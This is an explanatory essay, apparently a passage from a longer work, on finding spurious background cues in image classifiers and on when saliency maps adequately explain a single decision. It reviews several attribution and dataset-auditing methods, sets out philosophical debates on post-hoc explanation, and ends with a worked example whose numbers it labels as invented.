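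To test the tables, they trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. The watermark clearly stood out in the tables once 15% of the training zebra pictures had one. Accuracy on test pictures stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%. But the rank was a poor guide to how much the networks relied on the watermark. Beyond 25%, it moved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the accuracy gap between watermarked and clean pictures grew from 3.6 to 50 points. By then, the network classified every watermarked picture as a zebra and every other picture as a horse.

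Accuracy is also a weak baseline. Comparing the class scores of the same pictures with and without the watermark might have exposed the cue just as early. Hinns and Martens had also put "watermark" on the list of parts to look for, which an investigator who didn't already suspect the watermark wouldn't do.

Hinns and Martens also made tables for photographs of people climbing, diving and fishing. They compared a network trained on pictures of each activity in its usual surroundings with one whose training pictures also included some unusual surroundings. The person ranked first in only one of the six tables. In the second network's tables, the person was more important for all three activities, and rock, water and sea were generally less important. This agrees with the difference in training, but they did not swap the backgrounds to check it.

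SpRAy and segment attribution tables inherit the faults of the maps they summarise. If a saliency method gives a black background zero attribution because of its baseline, combining many maps will not correct the error. Like XRAI, the tables average over each part's area, so they can hide a large meadow with faint attribution, or two cues whose attributions cancel. Clark and colleagues' maps marked a watermark regardless of what the network had learned about it. SpRAy could group such maps around a harmless watermark, and the tables could rank it highly. The investigator still has to edit the pictures to see whether the cue affects the prediction.

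### No suspect cue

Examining a network's internal units can also reveal cues nobody has thought of. Typically, each class score is a weighted sum of the units in the second-to-last layer. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked people what these units respond to. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 because the units in such networks often correspond to things people can recognise.

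For each of 232 ImageNet classes, Singla and Feizi chose the five units that contributed most to the class score on average. Five online workers then judged each unit from the five pictures that activated it most, heat maps of where it was active, and copies of the pictures altered to activate it even more. Singla and Feizi labelled a unit spurious if most workers thought it responded to the background or a separate object, and core if most thought it responded to the main object. They labelled 160 of the 1,160 units spurious, across 93 classes. All five units were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

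Singla and Feizi also used the labels to test other networks. For each unit, they took 65 pictures and added noise where the unit was active. Without noise, an ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of pictures of drakes (male ducks). Its accuracy fell by at least 41.5 points when the noise covered any of the spurious regions, such as the water, but by at most 4.6 points when it covered any of the core regions, such as the head. Drakes are an extreme case, and over all the classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on core regions as from noise on spurious ones.

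This approach can miss cues that have no particular location, such as the overall lightness of a picture. Five units per class are also too few for a complete list. Singla and Feizi found more spurious units at ranks four and five than at higher ranks, so they would probably have found more by checking further units.

One cue they missed was the bird feeder in pictures of hummingbirds. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, found that the top five units for "hummingbird" all responded to similar pictures. They used principal component analysis instead, which finds combinations of units that vary together across the training pictures of a class. The class score is then a sum of contributions from these components:

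s(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

For each class, a person looked at ten components. The display for each component included the five training pictures where it was strongest and an image that a program had generated, starting from plain grey, to activate it. The person marked the component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the object, the five pictures all contained that thing, and Grad-CAM highlighted it. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components remained across 233 classes.

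Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained the cue without the object. Four networks labelled pictures of bird feeders "hummingbird", even when there were bees on the feeder and "bee" was an available label. This is stronger evidence than a heat map because it shows what the networks do with unedited photographs.

They collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 cues, and called the collection Spurious ImageNet. For each class, they calculated an AUC for how reliably a network gives real pictures of the object a higher probability than pictures with only the cue. It should be close to 1. These are some of the averages:

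| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on a larger ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B, first trained on a larger ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |

The larger ImageNet has about 21,000 classes, including bird feeders, which may explain why networks pretrained on it did better. A photograph qualified only if at least two of four chosen networks misclassified it, so the AUCs do not estimate how often the cues cause mistakes in everyday use. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the adversarially trained ResNet-50, because it was one of those four networks.

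The components can also help explain a single decision. If the feeder component contributes 1.5 points to a photograph's "hummingbird" score, removing that component lowers the score by exactly 1.5. Removing the feeder from the photograph could have a different effect, because it would also change other components. The image generated for the feeder component showed features of red flowers as well as a feeder, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean the photograph contains a feeder.

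### Whether the background alone is enough

In many photographs, a bird feeder is enough for a classifier to predict "hummingbird". To find what is enough in a single picture, Carter, Jain and colleagues searched for a "sufficient input subset", the smallest set of pixels that keeps a network confident, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021).

The program by Carter and colleagues starts with the whole picture and repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss reduces the network's confidence least, replacing it with the dataset's average colour. It then keeps just enough of the last remaining pixels for the probability of the original label to reach a threshold, such as 90%. Testing every remaining pixel at every step would take over a billion runs of the network for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so for ImageNet they used gradients to mask many pixels at a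 time.

On average, 9.14% of the pixels were enough for Google's Inception network to reach 90% confidence on ImageNet pictures. Many of these pixels were near the edges. For a pizza, they were mostly on the rim of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were mostly in the sky. Unlike a bright patch on a saliency map, each set of pixels is known to be enough for the network's classification, because the program ran the network on those pixels alone and measured its confidence.

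People can't tell the class from most of these sets of pixels. Four people shown CIFAR-10 pictures with only 5% of the pixels left named the right class 19.2% of the time. The networks classified such pictures about as accurately as whole ones.

However, a set of pixels can be sufficient without being necessary. If the rim of the plate is enough for "pizza", the cheese may be enough as well, so covering the rim might not change the prediction. Carter and colleagues also found that different search programs produce different sets. One network's sets were concentrated along the bottom edge of the picture merely because of how the program broke ties. The sets also depend on the individual network. A ResNet-18 correctly classified 94.8% of the pictures reduced to its own 5% of pixels, but a second ResNet-18, trained the same way from a different random start, correctly classified only 25.8% of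 those reduced pictures.

Carter and colleagues argue that the pixel sets reflect real patterns in the data. They trained new networks on only the selected 5% of pixels and tested them on pictures reduced in the same way. One design reached 92.5% accuracy, as high as with whole pictures, compared with 50% when the 5% was chosen at random. But the program had selected the pixels to preserve the first network's answer, which was right over 90% of the time. The positions of the remaining pixels may therefore have contained information about the label.

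Tests of whether the background is enough by itself also miss backgrounds that affect the score only when the object is present. For example, the meadow in the toy classifier scores 0 without a horse, so no set of meadow pixels is sufficient, even though the meadow accounts for half the score when a horse is present.

### A cue missing from the picture

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, some decisions seemed to depend on a watermark that was missing from the picture. A map of the picture can't show such a cue, so the evidence has to come from the training data.

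Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, look for the parts of the training pictures that influenced a decision. They first compare the network's gradients for a training picture and the picture in question. These gradients are taken with respect to the network's weights, and show how changing each weight would affect the network's error (its loss) on that picture:

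influence = cos(gradient for the training picture, gradient for the picture in question)

The influence is positive if a small change to the weights that reduces the error on the training picture also reduces the error on the picture in question, and negative if it increases that error. Bacha and George then calculate how sensitive the influence is to each pixel of the training picture, draw the result as a map, and smooth it with SmoothGrad.

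In their main example, a ResNet-18 was trained to distinguish sheep from cows. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep but not in the test pictures. The network learned to rely on the square and often misclassified sheep as cows when it was missing. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mostly marked the sheep, which gave no hint of the cause. The most influential training pictures were sheep with the red square, and the map of one of them highlighted the square.

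This is only one illustrated example, but a separate test on CIFAR-10 supports the method. Bacha and George kept only the 20% of a training picture's pixels that their map ranked highest, then trained the network on that reduced picture for one more step. The network's error on the related test picture fell by 0.078 on average, whereas it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% of the pixels. Across 1,000 pairs of pictures, this difference was much larger than the sampling error. In another experiment, the maps were more concentrated on a planted patch as the network came to rely on it more.

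The method requires the training pictures and access to the network's gradients, which outsiders rarely have. Its maps are also gradient maps, so they can favour conspicuous features. A red square in a corner is very conspicuous, and a faint texture shared by all the training sheep would be a harder test. Influence is only an estimate based on a small change to the weights, so proving that the square caused the mistake would require retraining the network without it.

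### Access only to the outputs

Many companies offer image classifiers as an online service that returns only probabilities. SpRAy with LRP maps, Salient ImageNet's search for units and training feature attribution all need more than these probabilities. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities to find words that describe what a classifier associates with a class.

UNBOX starts with a general prompt, such as "a picture of a random object". An image generator turns it into a picture, and the classifier returns the probability of the chosen class. One language model suggests how to change the prompt, based on whether the probability is rising or falling and how far it still has to rise. A second language model rewrites the prompt, and the cycle repeats up to 1,000 times. UNBOX also tests words from successful prompts one at a time and keeps the five that produce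 the highest probabilities.

Carnemolla and colleagues compared the words with the true class names for 30 ImageNet classes. The table shows the average similarity, where higher is better.

| Method | Access required | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | weights and pictures | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| WWW | weights and pictures | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| DEXTER | weights | 0.47 | 0.34 |
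| UNBOX | outputs only | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Random words | none | 0.03 | 0.03 |

UNBOX did well for a method with so little access, but this comparison gives higher scores to words that name the object. If a classifier recognised space bars by a scene of someone typing, an accurate description of that cue would get a low score, as Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge. Their examples are more relevant to backgrounds than the scores are. Water, waves and sea animals often triggered "snorkel" in the ResNet-50, and scenes of typing triggered "space bar" in the vision transformer whether or not the key was visible.

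Carnemolla and colleagues also tested UNBOX on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto mostly matching backgrounds. It produced "branch" for land birds and "water" for water birds. They used these words to sort the training pictures and retrain a classifier, which raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 62.6% to 88.6%. Retraining with the true background labels gave 89.9%. The words therefore identified the right cue, although the retraining needed the training pictures as well as the classifier's outputs.

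UNBOX works poorly on cues that are hard to put into words. It failed on "howler monkey", where many training pictures have dense foliage in the background. The image generator may also add things the prompt doesn't mention, so a prompt about waves could produce a swimmer with a snorkel. The method is also slow. Each cycle takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so 1,000 cycles take more than four hours for one class.

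The words describe a class, not a particular decision. For a single photograph, replacing the background is still possible with access only to the outputs. The probabilities even reveal the difference between two class scores, because

ln(p₁ / p₂) = s₁ − s₂

For the horse in its meadow, the classifier assigned a probability of 84.4% to "horse" and 11.4% to "car". The natural logarithm of their ratio, 2.0, measures the lead of "horse" over "car".

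### What to do first when time is short

The published figures can't be used to rank these methods, because researchers tested them on different networks and cues. Delzer and Bender tested several ways to repair classifiers under common conditions, but SpRAy is the only method above that they included. The most consistently effective repair in their study was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which needs no labels for the cue. A program changes each picture just enough to flip the classifier's answer, and a person or a second model checks whether the object itself has changed. If it hasn't, the changed picture goes into the training data with its original label.

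The first half of that procedure can also expose a cue in a single picture. In an example from Delzer and Bender, the program changed a face from "not smiling" to "smiling" by making a watermark bolder, without altering the mouth. But the method needs an image generator suited to the kind of picture, and setting one up takes longer than pasting in a few new backgrounds.

For someone who has to judge one decision and has little time, a sensible order is:

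1. Replace the background of the picture with a fixed set of others. A large drop in the lead shows that there is something to look for.
2. Cover the object with a rectangle and see whether the label stays the same. If it does, the background may be enough by itself.
3. If the class is in ImageNet, look it up in Salient ImageNet and Spurious ImageNet. Neuhaus and colleagues found that many cues are shared by different networks, because they come from the training pictures.
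4. With access to the network and a few hundred pictures of the class, sort the maps with SpRAy or make a segment attribution table.
5. If the label is wrong and nothing in the picture explains it, look at the most influential training pictures. A shared tag or setting may be obvious before anyone makes a map of them.
6. If only the outputs are available and there is still no suspect, try UNBOX.

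When one of these steps suggests a cue, the next step is to remove it from the picture in question and record the change in the class scores, because a cue that matters for most pictures of a class may have had no effect on this one.

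## What a saliency map can be cited for when explaining one decision

Every explanation leaves something out, usually without harm, so a saliency map with a dark background could be a good short account of a decision. It could also leave out one of the causes. Philosophers of science have debated how to distinguish these cases for explanations of neural networks in general, and their arguments lead to a practical rule for backgrounds.

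### The charge of rationalisation

Saliency methods are post hoc, which means that they explain a classifier's output after the fact and don't change the classifier. Critics object that post-hoc methods produce rationalisations, plausible stories that need not match the real causes. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, states the objection as an argument with three premises:

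1. The explanation doesn't compute the same function as the classifier.
2. It doesn't reproduce the classifier's outputs perfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably provides little understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises. LIME, for example, fits a simple weighted sum to a network that works quite differently. Perfect accuracy isn't a realistic goal. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who points out that a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself, so nobody would need the original. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) cites proofs that, for most models of any complexity, computing an explanation that is both interpretable and exact is intractable. The dispute is therefore about the third premise.

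### The idealisation defence

Fleisher replies that scientific models also contain falsehoods and still provide understanding. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they didn't interact. A well-known model of food sharing among vampire bats assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Fleisher argues that LIME shares three benefits of these deliberate falsehoods, called idealisations. It is simple enough to follow. It greys out the parts of a photograph that make no important difference so that the reader can ignore them, much as setting molecular interactions to zero lets a physicist ignore those. It also leaves out some real causes so that people can focus on the ones they care about.

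This is a good answer to the general objection, because it shows that inaccuracy alone is no reason to reject an explanation. But Fleisher only claims there is no objection in principle. He admits that successful uses may be rare so far, partly because methods such as LIME and SHAP can disagree about the same decision.

For backgrounds, two of the three benefits are doubtful. Flagging works in physics because physicists know that real molecules interact, so they recognise that a model sets the interaction to zero deliberately. Someone reading a heat map can't tell whether a dark background had no effect, matched the baseline, had negative values that a ReLU removed, or faded when software scaled the colours.

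The benefit of focus depends on which changes matter to the reader. Fleisher notes that LIME can treat a feature as unimportant even though a large change to it would alter the output. He defends this because small changes are usually more useful to know about, such as a slight increase in income that a loan applicant could achieve. But moving a horse from a meadow to a harbour is a large change, and it is the one that matters for judging whether the classifier relied on the meadow.

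Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends incomplete explanations with a standard that makes them easier to test. When a council bans tall buildings, people accept two or three reasons without needing to know what happened in the members' brains. Zerilli argues that an explanation is often good enough for judging a decision if it is brief and lets people predict the system's behaviour on new inputs. "It used the snow" meets this standard for the wolf classifier, and also shows that the decision was unjustified.

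A map that marks only the horse leads a reader to predict that the label will stay the same if the horse is on a beach. If the label changes, the map fails Zerilli's test as well. He also concedes that these methods do not work well when many features contribute about equally, because a short list of features predicts poorly and a full list is no longer brief. A background with many weak cues is one such case.

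### Separating idealisation from deception

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks when a distortion is acceptable and gives an example of an unacceptable one. The modellers behind a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution simplified its calculations by assuming that deposits from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while deposits from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption. A saliency map that loses the background's contribution has a similar fault, because it attributes too much of the classifier's decision to the object.

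Sullivan's framework has five parts: the purpose of the explanation, the type of idealisation, the ideals behind it, the rules for testing whether it meets them, and the explanation that users see. The idealisation fails if any part is inadequate or doesn't fit the others. The last part matters because many users of AI explanations don't know how the model works, whereas users of the gas law know enough physics to see where the law is false.

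If the aim is to keep whatever made a difference and drop the rest, Sullivan suggests three possible rules:

- **Mapping:** the explanation must produce the same output as the classifier for every input.
- **Elimination:** removing anything the explanation treats as irrelevant must leave the decision unchanged.
- **Probability:** one of the other rules must hold with at least a certain probability.

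A saliency map doesn't produce labels, so the mapping rule hardly applies to it. Elimination does apply, and it can be tested on a single decision. If x is the photograph and R is the region that the map leaves dark, the rule requires

label(x without Y) = label(x), for every part Y of R

Sullivan knew of no experiment that had tested this. She suspected that LIME and SHAP often fail, because researchers had built classifiers whose most important feature didn't show up in the explanations.

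Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose consistency as a test, because there is usually no correct explanation to compare with. Each method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different ones. Different methods with the same goal should then agree about the same decision. If X₁ and X₂ are two maps in a comparable form and d measures the difference between them, agreement means

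d(X₁, X₂) < ε

where the tolerance ε depends on the context. Schuster and Boge consider these conditions necessary but not sufficient, since several methods can agree and all be wrong. Their study is conceptual and includes no new experiments.

Agreement between saliency methods is weak evidence that a map is right if the methods share a fault. For example, Grad-CAM and LRP's z⁺ rule both discard negative contributions. Disagreement doesn't prove an error, because the methods may measure different things. Replacing the background tests its effect on the decision more directly than comparing maps does.

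### When leaving out the background is misleading

Sullivan's elimination rule suggests that leaving the background out of an explanation is misleading if replacing the background would have changed this decision, and harmless otherwise.

In practice, testers can only try a fixed set of replacement backgrounds, and even if none of them changes the label, others might. If N backgrounds drawn at random produce no flips, the 95% upper limit on the true flip rate is

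1 − 0.05^(1/N)

which is about 6% for 50 backgrounds. Three difficult cases show what else the rule needs.

#### A large effect, but the same label

Suppose "horse" leads the only other class by 5 points in the meadow and by 1 point on every other background. The label stays the same, so the omission is harmless under the rule. But the probability of "horse" falls from 99% in the meadow to 73% elsewhere. Someone who acts on the label only when its probability is above 90% would act in the meadow but not on the other backgrounds. "Decision" in the rule should therefore mean what someone did with the output, which may depend on more than the label.

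Explaining a label can take far less of the picture than explaining the classifier's confidence in it. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) searched for sets of pixels that would reproduce the label or the confidence when the rest of the picture was set to zero. Using their own pixel ranking, they found that about 4% of the picture was enough for the label on average, but reproducing the original confidence took about 53%.

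A ResNet-50 labelled one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of pixels was enough to produce the same label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. A larger set raised the confidence to 0.757. Adding more pixels, until 82% of the picture was visible, brought it back down to 0.6 without changing the label. A saliency map showing only the highest-scoring few per cent of pixels could therefore fairly explain the label and still omit most of what determined the confidence.

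#### A narrow win

Suppose "horse" scores 10.0 in the meadow and "cow" scores 9.8. On other backgrounds, "horse" drops to 9.7 and "cow" stays the same. The meadow adds only 0.3 to the "horse" score, so a map could correctly assign it 3% of that score. But on other backgrounds the label changes to "cow", so an explanation of the decision that leaves out the meadow is misleading.

This verdict seems right, because someone told that the horse alone explained the label would make the wrong prediction for a beach. But any part of the horse that adds more than 0.2 points to the lead, perhaps an ear, was just as decisive. It is therefore fairer to say that the background changed the outcome of a close decision, and to give the size of the lead, because a flip doesn't show that the background was the main cause.

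Close decisions are also the ones that editing alone can most easily change. In the earlier example of the horse in six settings, pasting the horse back onto its own meadow reduced its lead by 0.2 points, which would be enough to produce a tie here. The flips are evidence about the background only if the label stays the same when the object is pasted back onto its original background.

#### A background that works only with the object

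In the toy classifier, the "horse" score is 1 for a horse alone, 2 for a horse in a meadow, and 0 for a meadow alone. If another class always scores 1.5, the classifier labels the picture "horse" only when both are present. Replacing the meadow changes the label, so the rule correctly classifies an explanation that omits the meadow as misleading. But the meadow didn't cause the label by itself, because removing the horse changes the label too.

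Real networks also respond to combinations of pixels. Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels in a photograph that was enough for a ResNet-50 to recognise a ladybug. When they uncovered a few more pixels, the label changed to "eft", a young newt, although the network had labelled the whole photograph "ladybug".

Replacing the whole background at once can hide effects that cancel out. Suppose the lead is 0.5, the grass raises it by 1 and a fence lowers it by 1. Replacing both leaves the lead at 0.5, but replacing only the grass lowers it to −0.5 and changes the label. Sullivan's rule covers this because it applies to every part of the dark region. Testing every part is rarely possible, since even 20 patches have more than a million combinations. A practical compromise is to replace the whole background, then separately replace any part that someone has reason to suspect.

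### What developers, doctors and affected people need

A developer wants the classifier to work on future pictures, so a background cue is worth investigating even if it did not change the label this time. A false alarm creates only some extra work. Sullivan thinks the probability rule may be good enough for finding bugs, but not for users who want to know the actual reason for a decision. Schuster and Boge add that debugging requires more faithful detail than most users want.

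The averages that developers rely on can hide the cause of a single decision. Suppose a tag appears on 1 in 1,000 X-rays and raises the "pneumonia" score by 5 points each time. Erasing it from every X-ray would lower the average score by only 0.005 points and change accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A developer who checked 300 random X-rays would have a 74% chance of not seeing the tag. Yet those 5 points could decide the label for a patient whose X-ray has it.

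Even a perfectly faithful saliency map can't establish what is wrong with a patient. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a model can predict outcomes well without working the way the phenomenon does. A faithful explanation of such a model describes the model accurately but not the phenomenon. A bright patch over the lung on the map may be a good place for a doctor to look, but the evidence of disease has to come from the X-ray itself or from other tests.

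Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists using an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also saw saliency maps. The maps made them more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. This is good evidence that the maps help on average, but Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations can't reliably reveal spurious cues.

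A saliency map is most dangerous when it looks right. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that doctors may follow bad advice because the explanation agrees with what they already believe. A map that marks the lung and leaves a hospital's metal token dark shows what a doctor would hope to see. To rule out the token's influence, the doctor needs to know whether the prediction stays the same without it.

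Someone who wants to challenge a decision that affects them needs the true reason for it, as Fleisher himself points out. If a bank tells an applicant that their income was too low, but it based the decision on something else, it hasn't given them the explanation it owed them. The idealisation defence therefore doesn't excuse telling someone that the label was based on the object when it was based on the background.

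*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that these methods provide something closer to causal explanations than to a decision-maker's reasons, and that presenting them as reasons may lead people to rely on them too much. A causal statement such as "the label changed when we replaced the background" is also easier to check, because anyone with access to the classifier can repeat the test.

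The person may also want advice, such as to retake the photograph in front of a plain wall. Sullivan warns that advice about what to change can hide the main cause of a decision, which may be something the person can't change. The advice should therefore come separately from the explanation.

### A worked report

Suppose a city bans lorries from a street and uses a classifier to check photographs from a roadside camera. The classifier labels one vehicle "lorry", and the city fines the owner, who says it is a van. The photograph shows the vehicle in front of a loading bay. An engineer makes a saliency map and tests the background. All the numbers in this example are invented.

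| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Scores | "lorry" 6.2, "van" 5.1, a lead of 1.1 |
| Map | integrated gradients for the "lorry" score, with signs kept |
| Baseline | black image, with a "lorry" score of 0.2 |
| Attribution to the vehicle | 5.4 points |
| Attribution to the background | 0.6 points (+0.9 and −0.3) |
| Background share | 10%, with the background covering 70% of the picture |
| Replacement backgrounds | 50 empty scenes from the city's other cameras, drawn at random before making the map |
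| Vehicle pasted back onto its own background | "lorry" 6.1, a lead of 1.0 |
| Mean background effect | −1.0, with a standard error of 0.1 |
| Mean lead on the new backgrounds | 0.3 |
| Label flips | 19 of 50, all to "van" |
| Background with the vehicle removed | "no vehicle" |

The attributions add up to 6.0, as they should, since that is the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. Pasting accounts for only about 0.1 of the 1.0-point drop in the "lorry" score, and it didn't change the label. The background wasn't enough to produce the label by itself. The vehicle wasn't always enough either, since the label flipped on 38% of the 50 backgrounds (95% confidence interval about 26% to 52%).

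The engineer can therefore write:

> The classifier labelled this vehicle a lorry in front of the loading bay but a van against 19 of 50 other backgrounds, so the label depended on the surroundings as well as the vehicle.

This gives the owner a good reason to ask the city to check in the registration papers whether the vehicle is a lorry, but it doesn't settle the question.

The engineer can also cite the map, as long as the sentence describes what the method measured: "Integrated gradients assigns the background 10% of the rise in the 'lorry' score relative to a black image." The 10% does not show that the background hardly mattered. The map also gives the city no evidence about how often the label changes in other places, so the city would need the replacement test for that.

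None of this supports the claim that "the model looked only at the object." "Looked" is ambiguous, and "only" means that the background had no effect. But even the map attributes 0.6 points to the background, and replacing the background often changed the label.

A completely dark background on the map wouldn't have justified the sentence either. If none of the 50 replacements had changed the label, the engineer could have written that the label stayed "lorry" against all 50 backgrounds. The true flip rate could still have been as high as 6%, and the scores might have changed a lot without changing the label.
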